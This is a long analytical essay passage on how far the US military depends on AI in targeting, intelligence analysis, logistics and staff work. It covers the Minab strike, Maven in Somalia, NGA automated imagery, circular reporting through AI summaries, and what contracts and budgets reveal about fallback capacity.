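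The fullest public account is the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A US official told its reporters that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the attack. This information did not reach enough other staffs and agencies, and the people who developed the target did not know about it. Investigators preliminarily found that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to Futurism, which cites The New York Times. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note went unseen partly because the relevant computer systems did not exchange information.

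Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for failing to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late November, O'Connor still listed over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried out the strike, although his own officials have told reporters otherwise.

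On the leaked evidence, Minab is a better example of approval failing when everyone relies on the same record than of AI choosing a wrong target. A lawyer could have spent an hour reviewing the compound and reached a conclusion that was right for the military building on record, but that building no longer existed. Another reviewer using the same database would have found the same entry. A search outside the database would have helped more, since Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

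Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. He may be right that software comparing old and new images could have flagged the new walls and the separate entrance, but he is comparing what the software could have done with what people did. In the common practice he describes, reviewers requested this comparison only after they noticed an anomaly. That seems backwards, because the software was most useful for finding changes that people overlook. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab.

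Human checking had also become weaker. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, created at Congress's direction in 2022. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work updating the lists of protected sites, which people at the Pentagon already knew were out of date. A headquarters that lost these people would depend more on the accuracy of the data in its software and have fewer people to correct it.

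If the Pentagon responds by connecting more databases, the next analyst's note may well reach the people who develop targets, but officers may also have more reason to assume that the platform contains everything they need to know. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up such errors.

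The official findings on the Minab attack might show how long reviewers spent on the compound and what they consulted, but the Pentagon had still not released them nearly nine months later. It took less than a month to give details of its mistaken 2021 drone strike in Kabul. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the Minab findings on 13 July. CNN later reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

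### The September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that holds hearings on human rights but does not write legislation, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Oliverio reported that witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses: Feldstein, representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, the director of a governance institute and an academic ethicist.

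The witness list includes no serving officer, Pentagon official or Palantir employee. The witnesses could explain why a fast campaign makes careful review unlikely, and two of their organisations have investigated strikes, but none had access to Central Command's approval logs. The hearing is therefore better evidence of what informed critics fear than of how long anyone spent reviewing a target. The armed services committees, which oversee the Pentagon, would be in a stronger position to ask for the logs.

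### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026) tries to make up for the missing records by counting civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. The study, *Maven's dawn*, which Airwars published with the news site The Intercept, relies on Katrina Manson's reporting that American special forces at Baledogle airbase received Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The table uses the counts in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the Intercept version. The deaths per strike and the changes are calculated from those counts.

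| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

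The share of strikes that harmed civilians could have risen by chance. It went from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), a rise of about 6 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of roughly 4 points to a rise of 17. That interval assumes that the strikes were independent and that Airwars was equally likely to hear of civilian harm in both periods. If local reporting improved, some of the apparent rise would come from better counting.

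Looser rules could also explain much of the rise in strikes. In March 2017 Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed and let commanders approve strikes more freely. The change came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period covers both sets of rules.

A better design would divide the data into three periods: before March 2017, from March to December 2017, and after December 2017. The looser rules applied in the last two periods, but forces had Maven only in the last. The middle period is short and may contain too few strikes for a firm answer. Researchers could also compare Somalia with Yemen, where Trump loosened the rules in the same year, if American forces in Yemen didn't have Maven too.

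But adjusting for the number of strikes could hide part of Maven's effect. If Maven helped drone crews find more targets, it contributed to the extra strikes and the deaths they caused. Separating the two explanations requires knowing which strikes began with a detection by Maven, and that information remains classified.

Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, and acknowledges that other factors contributed to the increase. This is a fair challenge to claims that AI has already made strikes safer, but it isn't evidence that AI made them more dangerous. There was reason to doubt the early algorithms. According to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. However, its accuracy at identifying tanks in snow is not a good guide to its accuracy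 on drone footage of Somalia.

One case in the article is more informative about checking than the totals are. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

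The software correctly detected a vehicle, so a reviewer who only confirmed the detection would have approved it. The important facts were who was inside and where they were going, which a vehicle detector could not determine. The public account doesn't include what else the commander looked at.

### Which logs would answer the question

In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer then said publicly that computer vision had helped identify targets, the first such statement about particular American strikes, according to Airwars. But when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, Tech Policy Press reports. If that is true, the records did not show even what each program contributed to each target.

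With that entry in place, four other records would show how much checking took place.

A useful log would record the time spent on each target, because an average can hide large differences. Reviewers who gave 900 targets one minute each and 100 targets 135 minutes each would average 14.4 minutes per target. The log would also separate new targets from prepared ones and record the dates of both the evidence and the review. For Minab, the age of the newest image that anyone opened would probably be more informative than the number of minutes spent on review.

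The log should also record refusals at every stage. A commander who approved all 1,000 targets received might have looked at none of them, or might have had a staff that had already rejected 300 bad ones. Reviewers can distinguish these cases only if they have a record of what analysts and lawyers removed earlier.

Requests for more information, such as a second satellite pass, may be the best sign that staff were thinking about the targets, and investigators could check whether the rate of requests fell as the pace of targeting rose. Suppose staff asked for more information on 20 of 200 new targets on a quiet day, and on 10 of 1,000 on a busy one. The rate would have fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent. Unless the evidence was much better on the busy day, the most likely explanation is that staff asked less often because they were short of time. Investigators could make this comparison without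 knowing which targets were wrong.

Finally, the log should record whether anyone consulted a source that did not come from the same database. A second officer who reads the same outdated entry does not provide an independent check. A business listing, a recent photograph or a call to an analyst who knows the area could have exposed the mistake at Minab. In Gaza, the human intelligence that officers reportedly had to find before accepting a Lavender prediction would count as an independent check if it came from a separate source.

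These logs would show whether people checked, but not how many mistakes they caught. Counting those mistakes requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, as in the laboratory. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies less in whether a person or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". A command could begin to estimate how many errors its reviewers had let through by investigating a random sample of its strikes, including those that seemed to go well. If it waited for complaints instead, it would mostly hear about strikes in places where survivors can reach a journalist.

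## Dependence in intelligence analysis and logistics

Dependence on AI can go furthest in routine intelligence and logistics work. A mistaken strike leaves wreckage that somebody may investigate, but nobody complains about a satellite photograph that no one took or a fuel pump that no one ordered. No commander signs for each output, and a single output matters so little that checking it is usually more trouble than the occasional mistake, so staff who skip the check are often being sensible. But later decisions rely on these outputs. A vehicle count goes into an assessment, which goes into a war plan, and by then nobody has much reason to ask where the count came from.

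Most safeguards in directives and targeting doctrine apply at the end of this chain, when an officer approves an attack. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that focusing on the last person in the loop draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing and processing data. An officer with plenty of time, good training and full authority to refuse may still rely on a count that no person has checked.

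### Images that no person has examined

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery for American forces. Its deputy director told Congress in March 2026 that automated tools did about 30 percent of basic analytic work (Markham, 2026, *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*). These tools look for changes between images, outline features and search for patterns. The agency also produces Maven's computer-vision models. In 2025, its director at the time reported millions of detections a day (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

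Checking one million detections at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or a day's work for 350 analysts. The agency has more than 15,000 people and could assign that many, but it bought the software to free them for other work. In practice, people can check only a sample, or only the detections that look important.

Some products now reach readers without anyone having worked on them. In June 2025, Whitworth announced that the agency had begun to give such products a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Software also writes the label, which, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, shows whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product or did both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions. He also said that in targeting, warning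 and navigation a person may still need to double-check the model.

The label is a good idea, and few organisations that use AI are as open with their readers. But it is attached to the product as a whole, so it is lost when a staff officer copies "14 launchers" onto a slide.

Whitworth reported that the agency had used automation to make 7,500 maps covering Latin America in about seven and a half weeks, at 20 minutes a map. He estimated that the old process would have taken seven and a half years, or 52 times as long. These figures show fairly clearly what the agency would lose without the software, but the effects of errors in the maps are harder to judge. Whitworth did not say how long it takes to check a map. If a proper check took two hours, checking them all would take 15,000 hours, or 50 people working full time for the whole seven and a half weeks. He did report that automation in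 the agency's maritime safety office had cut data-entry errors by 35 percent, so the manual method produced errors too.

Software also affects which images are collected. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* explains that the agency's analytics send alerts to "systems, collectors and analysts", and collectors decide where satellites look next. If a model misses a launcher in a forest, it sends no alert, so nobody orders a second pass and the archive continues to show an empty forest. An analyst who searches the archive a month later will find what looks like steady evidence that nothing is there. The agency could guard against this by directing a small share of satellite passes, perhaps one in fifty, to places where the model has found nothing, and having people examine the images without its help.

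More data will probably deepen the agency's dependence. In *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026), the agency's current director expects the volume of data to more than triple by fiscal 2032. If the basic work also triples and the analysts' capacity stays the same, people who now do 70 of every 100 tasks would do 70 of every 300, or 23 percent, and software would have to do the other 77 percent. The agency is hiring and retraining, so software's actual share may be lower. Bredenkamp said in May that a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization" was nearly ready, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

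The share of products with no human author is therefore an obvious indicator, and the agency could probably calculate it from its own labels. A high share isn't necessarily alarming, since automated notices about drifting buoys, for example, may be fine without an author, particularly if sailors report mistakes. It is more worrying when later assessments cite these products and nobody has looked at the underlying images in between. Publishing the error rate for a random sample would also help. The agency had accredited two models by May 2025, but accreditation tests a model before use and can't show whether its detections in use are right.

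### How a summary loses its origin

Language models raise the same problem with text. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) surveys American defence contracts and lists summarising intelligence among the uses of Claude on classified networks from November 2024. Whitworth (2024) said that computer vision also "sometimes renders automatic findings and text".

American intelligence analysts have to meet sourcing standards that predate language models. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires them to describe how good and credible their sources are and to explain their uncertainty. Directive 206, from the same year, requires finished analysis to cite its sources so that readers can find them. These rules assume that whoever cites a report has read it. A language model can supply a sentence and its reference together, which makes it easy to cite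 a report without reading it.

In the following invented case, one AI summary passes through three further documents.

| Document | What it contains | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| Interview report | A driver heard from a colleague that a brigade might move missiles to a cement works | The driver, whom interviewers had met once |
| AI summary, labelled as machine-generated | The brigade is moving missiles to the cement works | The interview report |
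| Daily intelligence report | Missiles are moving to the cement works | The interview report |
| Another command's threat assessment | The cement works is a missile storage site | The daily report |
| Commander's briefing | Two reports place missiles at the cement works | The daily report and the threat assessment |

The summary drops "heard" and "might" and so presents hearsay as fact. The analyst who writes the daily report copies the sentence and, like the summary, cites the interview report by its number, without opening it. This removes the AI label and makes the claim look better sourced, because an interview is more respected as a source than a chatbot. The analyst who writes the threat assessment cannot tell that a model was involved. The officer who prepares the briefing then finds the claim in documents from two commands and reasonably treats them as separate sources.

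The error makes the commander much too confident. Suppose the staff start with a 20 percent chance that the missiles are at the cement works, or odds of 1 to 4. A firm report is three times as likely to appear if the missiles are there as if they aren't, so it multiplies the odds by three. The commander believes there are two independent firm reports, which would raise the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69 percent. But there is only one report, and it is hearsay. If hearsay multiplies the odds by 1.5, they should be 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27 percent.

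Circular reporting, in which repeated claims from one source look like independent confirmation, can happen without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. Language models could make such errors more common because they produce summaries quickly and in confident prose. The natural way to check a claim could also fail, because an officer who asks a model whether other reporting supports it will get back a daily report, a threat assessment and a briefing all drawn from the same archive.

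Training may be creating another feedback loop. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that the NGA was starting to train leading commercial models on its own past reporting. If that archive includes products written by earlier models, later models may learn the same mistakes and then tend to agree with the earlier ones because they share those mistakes. The machine-generated label could be very useful here because engineers could use it to exclude those products from training.

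The same technology might also help solve the problem. Software can easily trace a citation back through five documents, which is tedious for a person. A program could attach the original report's number to every claim and warn an author who was about to count one interview twice. This requires citations to be preserved when text is copied, which may be achievable with routine engineering.

An inspector could take 200 citations from finished products and trace each one back to raw data, meaning an image, an intercept or an interview. The share that reach raw data is a useful indicator, but it would be 100 percent in the cement works case, where every document cites a real source. The inspector therefore also needs to know how often authors opened the originals, which access logs can show, and how many different originals the citations lead to. If 180 of the 200 citations reach raw data but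 lead to only 60 originals, and authors opened just 20 of those, the analysis is much less well founded than its footnotes suggest.

### Spare parts, stock and plans

Mistakes in logistics usually become obvious eventually, because an engine fails or a shelf is empty. That should make it easier to learn how far to trust the software, provided that someone records how often it is wrong.

Predictive maintenance is the best-documented case. Sensors on a helicopter gearbox, for example, record vibration and temperature. Software compares the readings with those from gearboxes that failed and estimates when this one will need replacing, so the crew can change it shortly before it would fail. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports that the Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years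 later, the services had pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

This is evidence that routine work does not always lead to dependence. The potential savings were large, since the Pentagon was spending about $90 billion a year on maintenance, and Army and Navy officials gave examples in which the method may have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets. The change still stalled because of personnel, parts, technology and habit.

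More worryingly, the audit also found that the services generally had no metrics for judging whether predictive maintenance worked. Of GAO's 16 recommendations, seven were still open in January 2026, six of them about metrics or monitoring. The Navy had adopted specific measures, such as maintenance hours per flight hour, and annual reporting. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had not finished either task. The Army expects its first predictive-maintenance programmes of record in fiscal 2027, and says that monitoring will follow once units have them. It could therefore come to rely on the forecasts before anyone knows how accurate they are.

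The accuracy of these forecasts is hard to measure because when a crew replaces a gearbox early, nobody sees whether it would have failed. The service can partly check this by sending removed parts to a workshop. If software orders the replacement of 100 gearboxes and technicians find serious wear in 30, the other 70 replacements were probably unnecessary, or at least premature. Failures that the software did not predict are easier to count, since the helicopter stops working.

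Units can also lose the capacity to fall back on scheduled inspections. GAO notes that temporary policy exemptions let units use the hours they save to clear maintenance backlogs on other equipment. This is a sensible use of people, but a unit that later lost the software would need those hours back to resume scheduled inspections.

Supply forecasts have a different weakness, which is that they can make themselves come true. The Defense Logistics Agency buys fuel, food, medical supplies and most spare parts for the American services, and has to estimate demand for several million items. Federal auditors kept defence supply chains on their high-risk list from 1990 to 2019, partly because of weaknesses in forecasting demand for spare parts. A simple forecasting rule adjusts last month's forecast towards what customers asked for:

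new forecast = old forecast + 0.3 × (recorded demand − old forecast)

Suppose units need 100 pumps a month, but the software forecasts 60, so the depot stocks 60 and issues all of them. If the software records every request, recorded demand is 100, and the forecast rises to 72, then about 80, then about 86. If it records only the pumps issued, recorded demand is 60, so the forecast stays at 60 and its measured error is zero. Mechanics learn to take pumps from grounded aircraft and may stop requesting new ones.

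More advanced models can use flying hours and weather as well as past orders, and may do much better, but they still learn mostly from peacetime data. The war with Iran exposed a gap of this kind. According to Defense One, Stanley said the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. The Pentagon is now adding supply, readiness and budget data to Maven. This will help commanders see whether they have enough missiles for a plan, but an error in a stock record could then change which targets look practical, and staff who carefully check the intelligence on a target might never question the missile count.

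Some software also proposes the plan. Stanley told Congress about a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool for Indo-Pacific Command, describing it as an AI layer for decisions about supply and risk. Drinkall explains that Thunderforge, a prototype from Scale AI and its partners, is meant to draft operations plans and orders, then test courses of action in automated war games. The testing could find flaws that a tired staff would miss, but it is less valuable if the planner and the war game share assumptions. For instance, if both assume that a port will stay open, the testing won't show whether the plan would fail if the port closed.

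Drinkall's own experiment suggests that the choice of model can alter a plan considerably. He ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for the warring countries and chose what to attack. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These were older, general-purpose models not adapted for military use, so the rates may be a poor guide to current systems. The study also concerned targeting, not supply. But a command that replaces one model with another should expect to test the new one's plans, even if its menus and file formats are identical.

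A depot can track how often its staff override the software by changing a proposed order before it goes out. Like a high approval rate, a low override rate proves little by itself, so the trend matters more than the level. Suppose clerks change 50 of 1,000 orders one year, and later demand shows that 35 of the changes were improvements. The next year they change only five. The drop is good news if the forecasts have become more accurate, but if their average error is unchanged, the clerks have probably stopped checking the orders. The depot can tell which has happened only if it keeps the software's original figure after a clerk overrides it.

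An inspector can also ask people to explain decisions, such as why a depot ordered 60 pumps. A clerk who understands the order might answer that units use 30 a month, delivery takes four months and the depot keeps a month's reserve, so it needs 150 and has 90. A clerk who can answer only that the system ordered them could not have recognized that an order for 600 was wrong. The share of stock and repair decisions that nobody can explain in this way is perhaps the most direct sign of dependence in logistics. The inspector should not accept an explanation written by a language model, because it would not show what the clerk knows.

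### GenAI.mil and everyday staff work

The largest group of military AI users uses it to write emails, reports and briefings. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, and about 500,000 were using generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). About 80,000 people in the department used such tools at the start of the second Trump administration. A day later than Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure in its headline, though the two figures may count different things.

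Counts of agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, are also inconsistent. Harper reports that an official put the number at 100,000 earlier in the year, while Stanley said in May that the platform had deployed more than 60,000. Many of the agents that staff create may never enter regular use. Stanley also said that the department had trained more than 30,000 people when the portal had 1.2 million users, or about one for every forty users.

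Like the number of Maven accounts, these figures measure use, not dependence. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes two anonymous officials whose accounts show how differently people use the portal. One has told the team to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn the skill. The other, who pays for Claude at home, warned against overselling. This official can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems, where the portal has no link to email and does not let this user build agents.

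The second account suggests that dependence is still shallow in some offices, however many people use AI. If a tool is awkward and slow, people probably keep their old methods. The first official's rule could change that. It also has a benefit, since people who never try the software can't learn its faults. But once every product has gone through AI, the office has no unaided work for comparison, so it can't tell whether the software improves the work or whether anyone could still do it without AI. The official could keep most of the benefit by reserving one product in ten for people working without AI. The team would stay in practice, and a reader who didn't know which products were made with AI could compare their quality.

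Offices that use AI to write the reports Congress relies on to oversee the Pentagon might lose some knowledge of their own programmes. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying that AI could draft in five hours an annual report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had told him that its AI-generated report was the best it had written in five years. That may well be true, but the team was judging its own report, and language models are best at producing fluent prose. Many such reports probably deserve no more than five hours. However, staff spent some of the old 200 hours finding out what a programme had done, and they retained some of that knowledge. An office could test its staff's understanding by having a colleague question them about the draft.

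Other uses are closer to decisions about force. Stanley told Congress that agents were replacing "static manuals" and giving real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. A searchable answer may be better than a manual that nobody opens. But if an agent misstates a rule, the officer who asked will repeat the mistake in a targeting meeting as their own knowledge, with nothing to show that it came from the agent. A legal office could test the agent by mixing questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, and publish how often it was wrong.

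The Pentagon might also have to ration these tools. Harper reports that Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", as the department and industry lack the computing power for it. In a war, targeting and intelligence would presumably get priority, and half a million daily users could find the portal slow or closed just as their workload rose. Some people went back to spreadsheets after the Pentagon withdrew Claude in 2026, but that is harder for a new clerk who has only ever checked an agent's output.

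## What contracts and budgets reveal

Outsiders can't see a depot's override rate or an analyst's access log, but governments publish contract awards, budget requests and some orders on staffing and training. A purchase shows that somebody wanted the software, but it doesn't show that a command couldn't work without it. Purchases are more informative when compared with what a military has stopped paying for, such as analysts, older systems and practice in working by hand.

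Maven is the best case to practise on, but two programmes share the name. The older one, at the NGA, produces computer-vision models and became a program of record on 7 November 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, which displays those models' detections along with much else. A reader who knows that "Maven" became a program of record in 2023 could mistake the Pentagon's 2026 order about the platform for the same event. Katrina Manson told DefenseScoop that she read the 2026 order as changing nothing for the NGA's programme, but that she meant to check.

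### Ceilings, orders and requests

In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System that allowed the government to order up to $480 million of work. The first order was for $153 million, about a third of that maximum, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*.

A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* reports an Army official saying that the Army had raised the ceiling in anticipation of demand and that "No acquisition decisions have been made", so the increase was not itself new spending. It was good evidence that officials expected demand to grow, and use of Maven did grow, from just over 20,000 active users that month to more than 100,000 by September 2026.

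Even the scope of this contract is unclear. CSIS writes that it did not cover work on the Maven Smart System until autumn 2025, whereas DefenseScoop and Defense Daily describe it as a contract for that platform from the start. An outsider would need to see the individual orders to learn what the money was spent on.

Budget requests are a better guide to the Pentagon's plans. Maven's main funding comes from a budget line called Mission Command Applications, which pays for licences, cloud computing and the engineering that connects new data. The figures below come from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026).

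| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million | Planned spending |
| 2026 | More than $240 million | Planned spending |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion | Requested |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year | Future requests |

The budget line would grow about eightfold in one year. Officials attributed the increase to Maven becoming a program of record, and part of it may be existing costs moving into a central budget, so the increase doesn't mean that commands would use Maven eight times as much. The Marine Corps, for instance, had finalised its own service-wide licence in September 2025, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

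News reports give different figures for the 2027 request because the figures cover different things. More than $1.5 billion is for access to Maven. The $2.3 billion figure also includes the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* spreads the $2.3 billion over five years, which appears to be a mistake. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request*, a law firm's summary, lists the full amount in the 2027 request alone, and the Pentagon plans to ask for nearly as much in each of the following four years.

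### Did Maven become a program of record?

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 gave officials until the end of September to make the Maven Smart System a program of record. The four-page memo contained almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had to hand its responsibilities for the platform to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. All the platform's contracts had to move to an existing Army agreement with Palantir.

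A program of record has its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. The 2027 request largely met the second requirement, because it planned funding through 2031. But Congress had passed neither the authorization act nor the appropriations act for 2027 by 3 September (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the funding was still only a request.

The administrative handover is harder to follow. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that Maven had a new programme director in August, but that an official would say only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as one Feinberg had ordered. Three weeks after the deadline, Vincent reported wider access for Marines but no completed transition. The Pentagon does not appear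 to have announced that it finished on time, so outsiders can confirm the order and the budget request but not whether the handover was completed.

Feinberg instructed the Pentagon's research and engineering office to adjust the timetable if any step would "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter". This suggests that he would rather miss his own deadline than interrupt the service. The instruction is better evidence of dependence than the deadline, but still modest evidence, since the same precaution would be sensible for any system in use during a war. Transportation Command, by contrast, told DefenseScoop that Maven was one of several tools it used and that it had no concerns about the transition. If that is accurate, it may have more to fall back on than a command that does everything on the platform.

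### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco compares the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, which had 20 people, with an Iraq-war cell of more than 2,000. Few figures about Maven suggest dependence as strongly, and CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of the platform's productivity.

The two headcounts in the passage that CSIS quotes may not cover the same kinds of staff. The corps had roughly 20 people "in its targeting cell", whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which may include people who supported it from elsewhere. A fair comparison would also count the people who support the newer cell, such as the engineers who maintain the platform and the analysts who label images to train its models. An invented example shows how much this could change the ratio. Suppose that only 500 of the 2,000 did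 work that the newer cell also needs, and that 80 people elsewhere support its 20. The ratio would then be 500 to 100, or five to one instead of a hundred to one.

Two decades of better drones and networks would also have saved some labour without any AI. The comparison leaves out error rates, so the smaller cell may have matched the older one's speed while making more or fewer mistakes.

What happened to the other 1,980 posts matters more for judging dependence, because running an exercise with 20 people doesn't abolish them. Army documents listing the posts each unit is supposed to have would show whether the corps still had trained targeting analysts in other sections. If it did, and they still practised the older method, the corps could reverse the saving in staff. If the posts had been cut, losing the software would leave 20 people with work that once took several hundred.

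### Buyers outside the United States

NATO's procurement agency completed its purchase of a version of the platform on 25 March 2025, according to Wikipedia. It went to Allied Command Operations, the alliance's strategic command, and NATO said the process took only six months. The speed shows enthusiasm but is little evidence of dependence, because the countries that supply most of NATO's forces have their own headquarters and systems. Those countries' records would be more useful, because they could show whether members had closed their own systems after the alliance bought a common one. Members that had done so would all need the same fallback at the same time if the common system failed.

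A clearer warning sign comes from Britain, where the Ministry of Defence signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2022 worth about £75 million. At the end of 2025 it awarded the company another three years of licences and support, worth about £240 million, without inviting rival bids. The annual cost rose from about £25 million to £80 million. The higher spending and lack of competition may mean that the ministry found leaving Palantir too disruptive, though it may simply have liked the product and wanted more of it.

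An agency's written reason for skipping competition can help to separate these explanations. American procurement rules have long let an agency stay with its supplier if switching would duplicate substantial costs or cause unacceptable delays, so an agency that relies on this exception is admitting that its supplier would be hard to leave. If the agency instead says that the supplier performed best in a recent trial, an auditor can ask for the results.

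### Following the fallback

Records of the systems that AI replaced are clearer evidence of dependence. Janes reports that the Army's 2027 budget request includes money to phase out older communications equipment while the Army buys a new command network. That equipment is not AI, but a similar entry for an old targeting system would show when units could no longer return to it. Stanley said Maven had replaced other systems. If the maintenance budgets for those systems have fallen to zero, the military can no longer fall back on them, even if it still has the computers.

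The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $60 million for a partial fallback, the Virtual Joint Operations Center, a command display that works in a web browser for users with poor connections. It would help a unit that lost its link to the cloud, but it probably wouldn't help if Palantir's software failed or the models were wrong. The $60 million is about 4 percent of what the Pentagon wants to spend on access to Maven.

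Contract terms on outages would reveal more. If a supplier promises to keep a platform running 99.5 percent of the time, the platform could be down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month without breaking the contract. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 strikes a day, about 51 strikes would fall within those hours. A refund for the lost time would do little to help the headquarters. It would help much more if the supplier had to provide a copy that runs on the command's own computers, or to help staff practise switching to it. The public accounts of the Maven contracts don't include such terms.

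Data rights determine whether a command could move its work to another system. The Marine Corps' October message on Maven describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Pentagon, according to Vincent. But a command could own every record and still be unable to use them in another program. An exported list of 5,000 targets is much less useful if it lacks the links between each target, its images and the officer who approved it. The contract should require a usable export, and the best proof that an export is usable would be a record of someone loading it into a rival system.

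Congress may strengthen the Pentagon's position. War on the Rocks reports that both versions of the 2027 defence bill would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government share technical data with other contractors for its own purposes. But the provisions are part of an effort to let the military repair its own equipment, so they may help more with engines than with commercial software. The Senate version is also narrower and doesn't settle how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers.

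Training records are useful only if they show what was taught. The Army's planned eight-hour Maven course could teach people to operate the software, to notice when it is wrong, or to do the task without it. Only the last two would reduce dependence. If a unit's training on Maven rises from eight hours to 24 while its practice with the manual method falls from 40 hours to none, its total training has halved and it has lost its fallback.

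### What a search would miss

A search of the Pentagon's budget for "artificial intelligence" or "Maven" would miss classified programmes, as well as much unclassified AI listed under names that don't suggest AI. HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities Software Pilot Program* describes a $402.8 million request for data and AI tools under that title. HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* describes another general budget line, which includes applications for time-sensitive targeting. In November the office that runs Maven became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America, so a search for its old name will miss its later records.

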